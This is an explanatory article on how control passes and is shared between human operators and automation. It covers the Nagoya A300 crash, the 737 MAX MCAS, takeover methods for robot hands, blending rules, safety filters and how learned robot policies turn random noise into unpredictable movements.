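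The solution is to set the integral term to the manual output minus the proportional term, which here is 40 − 10 = 30. The controller then adjusts the valve starting from 40 percent. Commercial controllers do this automatically. The MathWorks version has a tracking mode that keeps adjusting the integral term during manual control so that the controller's output follows the operator's.

This works because the accumulated correction is a number that software can overwrite. But an autopilot can also accumulate a correction in the position of a large part of the aircraft.

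### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed while trying to land at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard. The official account is the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996).

Two surfaces on the A300's tail control its pitch. The pilot moves the elevator by pushing or pulling the control wheel. The horizontal stabilizer, which has about three times the area, moves more slowly to trim the aircraft, so the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling. When the autopilot is on, it trims the stabilizer automatically.

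The first officer was flying the approach by hand. About 100 seconds before the crash, he accidentally triggered the go-around lever on the throttles, which pilots use to abandon a landing. Engine thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off above its approach path. The captain noticed, told him to disengage go-around mode, and warned him twice more that they were in it. But changing from go-around to landing mode required a particular sequence of selections, which the crew did not manage.

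Thirteen seconds after the first officer triggered the lever, both autopilots came on, still in go-around mode. FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a later summary of the accident, says the first officer engaged them. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission left open whether he or the captain did it, because the cockpit recording contains no clear statement from either. The commission thought the pilots might have wanted the autopilot's help to return to the approach path below them.

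The autopilot was now commanding a climb, while the first officer pushed the control wheel forward to descend. In most modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms would have disconnected the autopilot. In go-around and landing modes, his push moved the elevator, but the autopilot still controlled the stabilizer. Because the aircraft was not climbing, the autopilot trimmed further nose-up. In about 18 seconds the stabilizer moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit.

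At first the two surfaces roughly cancelled each other, and the aircraft regained its approach path. The first officer's pushing therefore seemed to be working, though it took a lot of force. He tried to relieve the force with the trim switches on his control wheel, but the engaged autopilot disabled both the switches and the sound that normally accompanied stabilizer movement. The cockpit was dark, and the trim indicators were outside the pilots' forward view.

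The autopilots disengaged about 56 seconds before the crash, but the stabilizer stayed where it was. The aircraft had become slow, and its alpha floor protection automatically added thrust. The A300's engines hang below its wings, so extra thrust pushes the nose up.

The captain took control at about 510 feet, 13 seconds after the autopilots had disengaged. The automation was no longer opposing the pilots' inputs, but the tail was still set for a steep climb. According to the FAA, he was surprised by how strong the resistance was even as he pushed the wheel fully forward. He reduced thrust, then increased it again when he decided to abandon the landing. The nose rose to about 53 degrees, and the aircraft climbed to 1,730 feet, stalled and fell.

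Automatic trim had acted much like a wound-up integral term. It kept adding correction as long as the aircraft failed to climb, and the first officer's push kept it from climbing. But disconnecting the autopilot could not remove the correction, because the stabilizer had physically moved to a new angle.

Leaving the stabilizer in place at disconnection is normally the right design, because an autopilot usually leaves the aircraft in trim and returning the stabilizer to a default position would cause a jolt. At Nagoya, this design left the captain with an aircraft he could control only by changing the trim, and it did not alert him to this. The trim switches worked again by then, but he used them only intermittently, which the Commission took as a sign that he never recognised the problem.

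Accounts differ on how much the first officer had told the captain. The FAA writes that the first officer had reported being unable to push the nose down any further. The Commission criticises him for not reporting the strong resistance in the control wheel, though it agrees that he mentioned the latched throttles, a sign that alpha floor had triggered. Even if he had fully reported the resistance, the captain would still have had to work out that the stabilizer was causing it.

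### Three earlier warnings

Airbus crews had pushed against their autopilots in the same way in 1985, 1989 and 1991. At Helsinki in 1989, an A300 captain also triggered the go-around lever by accident and pushed against the autopilot. After he disconnected it and added thrust, the nose rose to more than 35 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots. He recovered by turning the manual trim wheel nose-down, which suggests that a pilot who knew to check the trim had a chance of recovering, although the stabilizer had moved less than at Nagoya.

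At Moscow in 1991, an A310 pitched up to about 88 degrees and repeatedly climbed and stalled. The crew had disconnected the autopilot by pushing on the controls, but they believed it was still on. According to the FAA, they regained control after reducing thrust in a dive and unintentionally activating nose-down trim.

In 1993 Airbus issued a modification that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode, above 400 feet, if a pilot pushed on the controls with more than 15 kilograms of force. Airbus recommended the modification but did not require it, and China Airlines planned to install it when the flight control computers next needed repair. The autopilots at Nagoya came on at about 1,040 feet, so the modification would probably have disconnected them before the stabilizer reached its limit, if the first officer was pushing that hard.

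The Japanese Commission's 12 causal factors include faults in the crew's understanding and coordination, but also the design of the go-around lever, the lack of a trim warning, unclear manuals, and the failure to make the modification mandatory. The Commission recommended that Airbus prevent a prolonged push from producing such extreme trim, and alert pilots directly when the stabilizer is in or near that condition. The FAA summary's description of the investigation as focused primarily on crew error is therefore too narrow.

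### Taking over a robot hand

When a person takes over a robot hand, the mismatch can be much larger than a lever set 20 points too low, because every finger joint may be in a different position from the operator's. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Hand-in-the-Loop* with a VLA that controls two robot arms and two hands, each hand with 21 independently moving joints. The operator wears gloves that measure finger movement and presses a foot pedal to take over.

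In conventional teleoperation, the robot's hand copies the shape of the operator's hand. If the robot is gripping a drill and the operator's hand is open when they press the pedal to take control, the robot opens its hand and drops the drill. Li and colleagues call this sudden change a gesture jump.

Their solution is relative retargeting. The software records the shapes of the operator's hand and the robot's hand at takeover, then applies only the operator's later movements to the robot, so the robot keeps its grip if the operator's hand stays still. The software tracks how each fingertip moves relative to the wrist and thumb, and finds robot joint positions that reproduce those changes without making the fingers collide. As the operator's thumb and finger come together, the software gives more weight to an accurate pinch.

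Relative retargeting was compared with three alternatives. Direct switching copies the operator's hand immediately. Delta-command retargeting starts from the robot's current joint positions and adds the changes in the conventional teleoperation command. Jacobian mapping converts small fingertip movements into small joint movements.

Two operators tested each method on two tasks, one with a drill and one with a bread clip. In each trial, an operator established a grip, let the robot run autonomously, and switched to human control three times. Each method had ten trials per task, for 30 takeovers. Direct switching often made the robot drop the tool or release the drill's trigger. With relative retargeting, the robot kept its grip in nearly all trials, and the one failure on the bread clip task came from the operator's movement after the takeover.

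The headline result is a 99.8 percent reduction in "intervention jitter" compared with direct switching. Jitter here means the size of the change in the hand command at the moment of takeover, so the result does not cover shaking afterwards. On the bread clip task, the average change fell from 0.0438 to 0.000068. On the drill task, it fell from 0.0275 to 0.000265, a reduction of about 99.0 percent.

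A method that starts from the robot's current position should produce almost no jump, so these percentages mainly confirm that the software works as intended. The check was useful because delta-command retargeting also starts from the current position, and its jump still averaged 0.00623 on the bread clip task. The dropped tools are better evidence that takeover jumps matter in practice.

In a second experiment, the operators began with control already in their hands, which separated the quality of each control method from the takeover itself. Each method had ten trials per task, five by each operator:

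| Method | Average time to pick up and place parts | Failed grasps in ten trials | Trials in which the operator worked the drill's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian mapping | 68.0 seconds | 14 | 7 of 10 |
| Delta-command retargeting | 56.7 seconds | 9 | 8 of 10 |
| Direct teleoperation | 52.9 seconds | 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Relative retargeting | 42.8 seconds | 1 | 8 of 10 |

Relative retargeting was 19 percent faster than direct teleoperation at placing parts, but most of the gain came from the second operator, who saved about 16 seconds, while the first saved about 4. Two operators are too few to estimate how much a typical person would gain.

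Direct teleoperation worked better than relative retargeting for the drill's trigger. Li and colleagues explain that relative retargeting maps the fingers slightly differently, so operators sometimes needed a moment to adapt, and they had no sense of touch to guide them. Operators also reached the limits of how far they could move, as with the lever that could not close the valve, and had to disengage, reposition their hands and re-engage. They did this less often with relative retargeting than with direct teleoperation (17 times versus 21 in the parts task).

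All these takeovers were planned. An operator who takes over suddenly to stop a robot from breaking something may already be moving when they press the pedal, and relative retargeting would pass that movement straight to the robot.

### Going back before taking over

In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead kept the conventional arrangement in which the robot copies the operator's hand, so that a given command means the same thing in the original demonstrations, the operator's corrections and the policy's output. They therefore had to remove the mismatch between the operator's hand and the robot's before or during the takeover.

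The system stores the last five seconds of the robot's state. An operator who expects a failure chooses a point in that period, and the robot returns to its state at that point. A display then shows the operator's pose beside the robot's so that the operator can line them up. At takeover, the software blends the hand command linearly over two seconds, from the last command sent to the robot towards the operator's live command.

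The policy plans 32 actions at a time and normally carries out 25 of them, at 30 per second, before observing the scene again. An operator could therefore interrupt it with up to about 0.8 seconds of queued movement remaining. The blend starts from the last hand command sent, so the hand movements still in the queue have no effect.

Rollback gives the operator time to correct the mistake before it gets worse, but it can restore only the robot's position. Zhu and colleagues could not use takeover in one of their five tasks, rotating a marker in the hand, because returning the fingers to their earlier positions would not return the marker to its own. Rollback has the same problem in a moving car, which cannot return to where it was five seconds ago.

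The two teams also record takeovers differently for training the policy. Li and colleagues save the command that the robot carried out. Zhu and colleagues save the operator's command, even during the two seconds when the robot is following a blend. The difference is small if the poses are well aligned, but otherwise Zhu and colleagues' training data contain commands that the robot did not fully carry out.

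After 50 corrections collected this way, the policy's success rate at passing a marker between the robot's hands rose from 10 to 65 percent, measured over 20 trials. This suggests the takeovers produced useful training data. But Zhu and colleagues compared training methods, not takeover methods, so the result does not show how much rollback, alignment or blending contributed.

### A remote driver's steering wheel

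In an ordinary car, the steering wheel turns with the front tyres, so it usually matches their angle when a driver inside the car takes over. A remote driver's wheel has no mechanical connection to the car, so it may not match. In a car whose steering wheel turns 15 degrees for every degree at the tyres, a bend that needs 4 degrees at the tyres needs 60 degrees at the wheel. If the remote wheel is centred at takeover, copying its position would steer the car straight ahead instead of around the bend.

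Relative control would prevent the jump, but the centred remote wheel would then correspond to a 60-degree turn. To drive straight after the bend, the driver would have to hold it 60 degrees the other way. A robot operator can disengage and reposition a glove while the robot holds still, but a driver cannot disengage and reposition the wheel at speed. It is therefore safer for a motor to turn the remote wheel to match the car's steering angle before the switch, provided the driver is holding the wheel loosely enough for the motor to move it.

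### The cost of a smooth switch

A gradual blend prevents a jump by delaying the effect of the operator's commands. In a linear two-second blend, the operator's input makes up 25 percent of the command after half a second, 50 percent after one second, and all of it only after two seconds. Aligning the operator's hand with the robot's does not remove this delay. If both start with a finger joint at 40 degrees and the operator immediately bends theirs to 60, the command sent to the robot is only 45 degrees half a second later.

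This is acceptable for a robot that has gone back to a safe position and is holding a marker, but it would be far from acceptable for emergency braking. Uber's test car could have stopped from 43 mph in about 68 feet under full braking. Phasing in the same braking over two seconds would have increased that to about 125 feet. A system that blends commands therefore needs to apply some of them immediately, particularly braking and stopping. Combining two commands also raises the question of who is in control if the combination lasts.

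A smooth switch can also hide that control has passed. A jump is unpleasant, but the operator can tell from it that something has changed. With relative retargeting, a robot that is holding still stays still after a successful takeover, but it also stays still if the pedal press did not register and the policy is merely pausing. The operator may not find out which has happened until they move or the policy moves the robot.

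Neither robot study measured whether operators knew who had control. People can miss a change of control even in much more dramatic conditions. The Moscow crew still believed the autopilot was on while their aircraft repeatedly climbed and stalled. Removing the jump at takeover makes a separate signal of the transfer more important.

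## Who is in control when human and machine commands are combined?

When commands are blended for two seconds at takeover, the operator ends up in full control. In shared autonomy, software combines the operator's commands with its own throughout the task. Each party's authority (how much its commands determine what the machine does) can change many times a second without any visible sign. Shared autonomy often makes a task easier. But experiments have mostly measured how much control people feel they have, and people can feel in control without knowing whether they or the software caused a movement.

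### Linear blending

One of the most widely used methods is linear blending, a weighted average of the two commands:

executed command = (1 − a) × human command + a × machine command

The machine's share of the combined command, a, runs from 0 for pure teleoperation to 1 for full autonomy. Suppose a is 0.7, and the operator commands a robot arm to move forward at 0.10 metres per second while the software commands it to move back at the same speed. The combined command is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × (−0.10) = −0.04 metres per second, so the arm moves back even though the operator is commanding it to move forward.

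The operator would have to command about 0.23 metres per second to hold the arm still. If the joystick's top speed is 0.10 metres per second, the operator can slow the arm's retreat but cannot stop it. Someone who did not know the commands were being blended might reasonably suspect the joystick was wired backwards.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) showed in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* that many earlier kinds of assistance fit this formula, including force fields that push a robot away from obstacles and virtual guides that hold it to a path. They also proved that a blend cannot trap a robot permanently unless the software cancels every possible input, or has a share of 1 and always commands the robot to stay still. In all other cases, some input will move the robot, though not necessarily where the operator wants.

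### Choosing the machine's share

Giving the machine a fixed share of control is easy to explain to an operator, but it gives the machine as much authority when it is wrong as when it is right. Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that the machine's share should grow with its confidence about what the operator is trying to do.

The software first predicts the operator's goal. The simplest version picks the nearest object. A better one also considers the path so far, because an operator who has made a long detour from the direct route to an object is probably not heading for it. The software then plans a route to the predicted goal and blends the next step with the operator's command. One measure of confidence in the prediction is 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is a cutoff beyond which confidence is zero. With a cutoff of 50 centimetres, confidence is 0.8 at 10 centimetres.

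Researchers tested two settings on eight students, who controlled a robot arm by moving their bodies in front of a camera. The timid setting increased the machine's share of control as its confidence rose, but never gave it full control. The aggressive setting gave it full control as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. In half the tasks, the researchers made the software start with the wrong goal.

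Tasks took about 30 seconds longer on average when the software had the wrong goal, and the delay was especially long with aggressive assistance. On hard tasks where the software had the right goal, every participant was faster with aggressive assistance. The researchers estimated that aggressive assistance would save time overall if the software was wrong in less than 16 percent of cases. That threshold is too rough to apply to other robots because the study had only eight participants and two objects to choose from.

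Some participants followed the robot's movements under aggressive assistance without realising they were not in control. The robot was doing what they intended, so they mistook its movements for their own. This is mode confusion without a surprise, as in Degani's example of driving ten miles without remembering that the cruise control was on. When the robot headed for the wrong object, participants quickly moved against it, which lowered the software's confidence and gave them back control. They could correct the robot because they could see its mistake, but a plausible, slightly wrong movement would be harder to notice.

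Later systems calculate the automation's share of control differently. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), the share rises with confidence about the operator's intent but is capped at 0.8, so the operator always has some control. *BlenDAgger* (2026) gives the operator more authority when the two commands diverge, when the operator's input is large, or when the policy's input is unlike its training data. It also smooths changes in the share to give the operator time to react.

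In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) had the software choose actions that kept the expected cost of reaching the operator's goal low while it was still uncertain what that goal was. Users finished faster and with less input than when the software predicted a goal and then blended its commands with theirs. Their ratings were mixed, however, because some disliked losing control.

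### Blending with a learned policy

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, combined teleoperation with a pretrained VLA. Their system, whose name stands for Shared Autonomy for Policy Steering, has three settings. Takeover gives the operator full control of the arm's movement whenever they move the joystick. Equal blending sets a to 0.5. The third setting, Cosine, calculates a from the angle θ between the two commands:

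a = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

At 90 degrees the shares are equal, and when the commands are directly opposed the operator has nearly all the authority. The earlier conflict, with the operator commanding 0.10 metres per second forward and the machine the same speed backward, therefore ends very differently depending on the rule:

| Rule | Machine's share | Arm's movement |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-based, at the 0.8 cap | 0.8 | 0.06 m/s backward |
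| Equal blending | 0.5 | None |
| Cosine | 0.002 | Almost 0.10 m/s forward |
| Takeover | 0 | 0.10 m/s forward |

The cap of 0.8 leaves the operator some influence but not enough to stop the arm. Cosine's drawback is that small corrections have almost no effect. An operator who steers 30 degrees away from the policy's course gets less than 1 percent of the authority. Between 60 and 120 degrees, the machine's share drops from 95 to 5 percent, so steering a little further can take the robot from barely responding to the joystick to following it.

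Under all three settings, letting go of the joystick gives the policy full control rather than stopping the robot. The gripper follows a different rule, which prevents the policy from immediately reversing an operator's command to open or close it. On the real robot, this protection ends after five seconds, so the gripper's behaviour can change without new input from the operator.

Fourteen people tried SAPS in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup while watching through a webcam. Participants rated their workload from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning less work:

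| Method | Success in simulation | Success on hardware | Workload on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 8.3% | 8.3% | Not applicable |
| Teleoperation | 44.0% | 34.5% | 53.8 |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 38.5 |
| Cosine | 75.0% | 67.2% | 41.2 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 36.2 |

All three settings did much better on hardware than either the person or the policy alone, and participants gave input less than half the time. In simulation, equal blending did no better than teleoperation. Zhou and colleagues attribute its higher workload in simulation to one task that required participants to keep moving in the opposite direction to the policy. Equally weighted commands cancel out when they point in opposite directions.

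The best hardware result, 77.4 percent, came from Takeover, which does not blend the arm's movements. This result supports letting people and policies alternate quickly more than it supports averaging their commands. The paper compares each setting with teleoperation and full autonomy but reports no test of whether Takeover outperformed the other two settings.

SAPS recorded success, time, intervention, workload and preference, but not whether participants knew who had caused a movement. The researchers hid the active setting from participants to avoid biasing their ratings. Hiding it was sensible for comparing preferences, but participants then had to work out from the robot's behaviour how much authority they had.

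A man with quadriplegia who was very experienced at controlling robots also tried the system at home. On hardware, he succeeded equally often with SAPS and teleoperation, and was 15.5 percent faster with SAPS. He still preferred teleoperation and found it less work. We can't tell from one person how common this is, and he had no training with SAPS, but skilled operators may benefit less from help and be hindered more by unpredictable movements.

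Other systems add the commands together instead of averaging them. In the copilot mode that Li and colleagues built for their robot hands and arms, the operator's wrist movements adjust the path the policy has planned for the arm. When the wrist stops moving, the adjustment fades and the arm continues with the policy's movement.

### When two safe commands cause a collision

*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out that blending a safe human command with a safe machine command can produce an unsafe path. For example, if the operator steers a robot right to avoid a post and the software steers it left, an equal blend drives the robot straight into the post.

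Learned policies are prone to this problem because their action distribution can be multimodal, with several distinct likely actions, such as passing on the left or on the right. The operator may not know which the policy has chosen until the robot moves. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Cosine and equal blending can cause such collisions, though with Cosine an operator can back out by pushing directly against the policy.

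Checking the human and machine commands separately is not enough, because two safe commands can produce an unsafe one when blended. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) therefore apply a safety filter after the blend. This software alters a command if it would lead to a state defined as unsafe.

### How a safety filter changes a command

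A common kind of filter makes the smallest change that satisfies a constraint. In mathematical terms, it finds the command u that minimises

‖u − requested command‖²

among all the commands that the constraint allows. For example, a rule might limit a robot's speed towards a wall to its distance from the wall in metres × 1 per second. At 0.2 metres from the wall, a request for 0.5 metres per second becomes 0.2 metres per second. The filter would not change a request for 0.1.

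If the operator keeps requesting 0.5 metres per second, the robot moves at that speed until it is half a metre from the wall and then gradually slows. It takes about 2.3 seconds to cover the distance from 0.5 to 0.05 metres, compared with 0.9 seconds without the filter. To an operator who does not know about the limit, the robot seems to be losing power or to have a slow connection.

Pushing harder does not help the operator diagnose the problem, because every request above 0.2 metres per second has the same result at that distance. A diagonal command is even more confusing, because the filter reduces only the speed towards the wall. If the operator requests 0.5 metres per second towards the wall and 0.5 along it, the robot veers to the side.

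A filter can also leave the operator with an oversized command. Suppose the obstacle is a person instead of a wall, and the operator is holding the joystick fully forward when the person steps aside. The limit disappears, and the robot speeds up from 0.2 to 0.5 metres per second although the operator has not moved the joystick. This resembles integrator windup, except that the excess command comes from the joystick position rather than the controller's integrator.

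Filters do not always enforce their constraints. Guler and colleagues tested theirs on a simulated arm moving through a shelf-like frame, on a planned path that deliberately cut into the frame's edges. The filtered arm averaged 16.8 collisions per run, compared with 44.1 when the software ignored obstacles and 19.3 when it treated avoiding them as one goal among several. Some violations remained because the software worked in discrete steps and found only an approximate solution at each step.

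Ten people then used the arm in virtual reality to put cubes in a basket. Some preferred direct control without assistance or a filter, and the others preferred filtered assistance. The paper's abstract reports an overall preference for filtered assistance, but the researchers found no significant difference between any two arrangements in the combined ratings. The filter without assistance led to the fewest collisions, which suggests that a person may not need blended commands to benefit from protection against obstacles.

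### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX shared control with software when they had good reason to think they were flying by themselves. MCAS, the nose-down trim function behind the 2018 Lion Air crash, activated only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up, and a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing had not mentioned MCAS in the pilots' manual.

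With MCAS, the pilots moved the elevator while the software moved the stabilizer, and the aircraft responded to both, as at Nagoya. MCAS did not filter the pilots' commands or combine them with its own in a weighted average. At Nagoya the autopilot was on and in a named mode, but MCAS had no mode indication.

According to Indonesia's final accident report, one MCAS activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switch on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switch. Pulling back on the control column normally stops automatic nose-down trim on a 737, but it did not stop MCAS. Pilots might have expected pulling back to give them full authority, but it had only part of its usual effect.

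All 189 people aboard the Lion Air aircraft died. In March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. By then Boeing had told airlines how to respond to unwanted trim. According to Ethiopian investigators, the crew switched off the electric trim, which also disabled MCAS, but could not trim the aircraft by hand. Electric trim later came back on and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew needed to know which system was acting and to have a practical way to undo what it had done.

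In a 2019 review, the NTSB found that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise and counter unintended trim. Boeing's simulator tests of that assumption did not reproduce the alarms that a faulty angle sensor would also set off. In the actual flights, pilots had to work out what was moving the stabilizer while dealing with a stall warning and conflicting airspeed readings.

The MCAS redesign that the FAA approved in 2020 compares two angle-of-attack sensors and activates the system only once each time they show too steep an angle. It also ensures that pilots can overcome the trim by pulling on the control column alone. This is a much stronger guarantee than a rule that leaves an operator a fifth of the authority, because the pilots always have enough authority to override MCAS.

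### Feeling in control

Sense of agency is the experience of controlling events through one's own actions. According to one theory, people compare what they expected an action to do with what happened, and feel less in control when the two differ noticeably. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, tested how blending human and machine commands affects the sense of agency.

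Twenty-four participants used a joystick to guide a robot arm to an object while the software steered it along the direct route. The joystick set the speed, and combining the commands affected only the direction. The robot stopped when the participant let go of the joystick, the opposite of what happened in SAPS.

As the machine's share rose, participants felt less in control and the robot's path became shorter. Across 120 ratings, longer paths were associated with a stronger sense of agency (correlation of 0.52). In some trials, though, a high machine share produced a nearly direct path and the participant still rated their sense of agency as neutral or higher.

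The researchers also asked participants to compare pairs of trials and say which had more assistance. Most answered correctly when the shares differed by 0.2 or more, but most thought the shares were equal when the difference was 0.1. Participants made these judgements just after two short trials, knowing they would be asked to compare them. An operator busy with a real task would probably be less sensitive, especially if the share changed gradually.

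When participants could set the share with a dial, its average was close to 0.5 in just over half of the trials. This is weak evidence that people like equal control, because the dial started at 0.5 and that may have influenced their choices. In two-thirds of trials, participants did not change the share during the task. About a fifth of trials had a share near 1, and fewer than 5 percent were pure teleoperation. Evidently, some participants were still willing to use the robot's help despite losing some sense of control.

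*Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) compared two safety filters in a car-racing simulator study of 83 people. A conventional last-resort filter left the driver's commands alone until the last moment at which the car could stay safe, then replaced them entirely. A human-centred filter acted earlier and changed the steering and pedal commands as little as possible. Both filters used the same learned estimate of danger and displayed visual cues when they intervened. A third group drove without a filter.

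The human-centred filter intervened during 30.3 percent of the driving time, compared with 19.7 percent for the last-resort filter. But its average change to the driver's commands was smaller, 0.184 compared with 0.305 on the study's scale. Drivers using it felt significantly more in control than those using the last-resort filter. They also left the track much less often than unassisted drivers, but the difference in collisions was not significant.

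Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter does not reduce agency compared with having no filter, because they found no significant difference between groups of 29 and 25 people. But the study may have been too small to detect a modest loss, and unassisted drivers did report the strongest sense of control on average.

The researchers also asked drivers whether the assistant's actions were predictable or sometimes surprising. Drivers with the last-resort filter gave significantly lower predictability ratings than the unassisted group, and the paper reports no such difference for the human-centred filter. The comparison is a little odd because the unassisted group had no assistant to rate, although the researchers had told all the drivers that they might receive AI help.

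Small, early interventions seem better than sudden ones. But software changed the drivers' commands almost a third of the time, and the drivers felt nearly as much in control as people driving alone. They may have understood and welcomed the changes, or they may not have noticed many of them. Ratings of felt control would be the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether drivers knew when the software was changing their commands.

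### Help without confusion about who is acting

The benefits of assistance are large. In SAPS, people who would have failed about two-thirds of the time with teleoperation succeeded with assistance in about two-thirds of trials or more. For someone who cannot make precise movements with a joystick, that improvement could determine whether a robot arm is useful at all.

But the SAPS results also suggest that operators don't have to give up knowing who is acting. Takeover, which had the highest success rate on hardware, lets the operator control the arm while moving the joystick and the policy control it otherwise. Cosine did best in simulation, where it also gave almost all authority to an operator who pushed directly against the policy. In ordinary manipulation, there is a good case for giving control to a person who clearly opposes the machine.

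A safety filter is meant to overrule some human commands, so it cannot follow the same rule, but it can make its interventions noticeable. *A Study of Shared-Control with Force Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance* (2022) describes a wheeled robot whose operator feels a push on the torso when the robot nears an obstacle. In one arrangement, the software also steers the robot away. The push begins 25 percent further from the obstacle than the steering does, so that the operator does not feel it lag behind the robot's change of course.

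*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) reports that conveying the robot's intent to the operator during shared control was associated with closer agreement between the two and smoother coordination. Participants also reported whether they could perceive and understand the robot's cues. Agreement alone would not show that operators understood the robot's intent, because they could be following the machine without realising it, as some of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants did.

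Researchers could test operators' knowledge by pausing a task at random moments, asking who had caused the last movement, and comparing the answers with a log of the human, machine and executed commands. The racing and sense-of-agency studies already recorded the commands needed to measure how far the machine departed from the human's input. The closest either came to this question was to ask participants after each task how much they felt they had caused the movement they saw.

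## Can an operator tell what a learned robot policy will do next?

An operator can often guess what a robot with a learned policy is working towards, because the instruction names the task and the robot's movements give clues. The robot's next route, grasp or subgoal is much harder to predict. The same camera image can lead to different movements, and which one the robot makes may depend on random numbers the operator never sees. Some policies also generate a written plan, but the robot does not reliably follow it.

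| What the operator wants to know | Autopilot | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| What could it be doing? | The manual lists the modes | Nobody has a list |
| What is it doing now? | The display names the active mode | The operator judges from its movements |
| What would change that? | Conditions that engineers wrote down | A new image or a new random sample |
| What comes next? | The armed mode and the target | The queued actions, and sometimes a text plan |

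Pilots often misunderstand the autopilot's rules, but they or an investigator can look them up afterwards. A learned policy's choice of subgoal or route is implicit in a neural network's activity, so there is no rule to look up.

### Modes around the policy

Operators still need to know which mode the software around a policy is in. In *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), operators help several robots only when something goes wrong. Each robot is running by itself, waiting for help, rewinding or under human control. When a detector raises an alarm, the robot joins a queue and the software assigns it to an idle operator. If that operator has not been watching, they lack the up-to-date understanding of events that Bainbridge thought people needed before taking over.

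Rewinding returns the robot to an earlier position while a person restores the scene, for example by putting spilled marbles back in a cup. The software goes back to the latest moment when its measure of trouble was at most a fifth of the current value. An operator could know that the robot is rewinding without knowing how far it will go, but the stopping point is an explicit target, so a display could show it.

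Some policies also have something like internal modes. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that outputs one marker before text and another before actions. The text lists the whole plan, the completed steps and the next step. An operator could read this text much as a pilot reads a mode display, if the actions matched it.

### How random noise becomes a movement

Some people demonstrating a task may pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right. A simple policy trained to minimise its average squared error would average the two paths and hit the obstacle, just as an equal blend of two safe commands can. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) introduced a policy that can represent several distinct actions instead of averaging them. Robotics papers call these alternatives "modes" of the distribution, but unlike an autopilot's modes, they have no definitions or names.

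Flow policies, a related type, are easier to follow step by step. The software draws random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them until they form a plausible action chunk:

new value = old value + (1/n) × v(old value, observation, τ)

Here n is the number of steps, τ runs from 0 to 1, and v is the direction of change the neural network has learned.

Suppose that an action is a single number, with +1 for passing on the right and −1 for passing on the left, and that the demonstrations contain equal numbers of each. For starting noise from a standard normal distribution, the ideal direction of change is then

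v = (tanh(τx / (1 − τ)²) − x) / (1 − τ)

where x is the current value. If the starting noise is 0.5, five steps give 0.40, 0.33, 0.34, 0.60 and 1.00, so the robot passes on the right. Starting from −0.5, the same steps end at −1.00 and it passes on the left. The scene is identical in both cases, so the operator could not have predicted the side by studying it more carefully.

A diffusion policy also turns noise into actions, but in the version that *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes, the software adds fresh noise during the process, so the actions depend on both the initial noise and the noise added later.

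### When successive chunks disagree

A robot usually carries out only part of a chunk before the policy generates the next one from a newer image. If a chunk has 50 actions and the robot carries out 25, the other 25 cover the same period as the start of the next chunk. *SEAM* (2026) explains that the two chunks may still conflict because each starts from independent noise. One might have the robot grasp an object from above and the next from the side.

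Successive chunks would disagree half the time if left and right stayed equally likely, but once a robot has moved left, the images it receives will usually make left more likely. Disagreement is therefore most likely early on, before the robot's position favours either route.

Delay makes the problem worse. *DiscreteRTC* (2026) cites a large policy that takes 321 milliseconds to generate an action on a server-grade chip, while controllers typically need a command every 20 to 50 milliseconds. The robot therefore has to keep following an old chunk of actions while the policy computes a new one. In an example from *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025), the old chunk takes the robot above an obstacle, and the new one, which arrives seven steps after the computation began, takes it below. Either route would work, but switching between two such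 routes can make the robot jump, according to *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026).

Engineers have tried several ways to join the chunks. Black and colleagues tested the methods below on 12 simulated tasks and six tasks with real two-armed robots, such as folding shirts and lighting a candle. They tested synchronous execution only on the real robots and bidirectional decoding only in simulation.

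| Method | How it joins chunks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous execution | The robot pauses while the policy computes | On real robots, it completed work more slowly as delay increased |
| Temporal ensembling | The software averages overlapping chunks | It did poorly in simulation even without delay |
| Bidirectional decoding | The software generates many chunks and selects one | In simulation, it did worse than real-time chunking as delay increased |
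| Real-time chunking | The software generates a new chunk to fit the old one | It had the highest average rate of progress on real robots at every delay |

Temporal ensembling averages a policy's overlapping action predictions, so it can average a plan to go left with a plan to go right, the same mistake a simple policy makes. When Black and colleagues added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay on real robots, temporal ensembling made the robot oscillate so strongly that its protective stop triggered. For an operator, that stop would be an indirect mode change, made by the surrounding software because the policy's predictions conflicted.

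*Bidirectional Decoding* (2024) instead draws chunks from a strong and a weak policy and keeps those closest to the previous decision. It then rescores these and chooses the best. This avoids averaging incompatible movements but takes a lot of computation. In the simulated comparison, the software generated 64 chunks each time.

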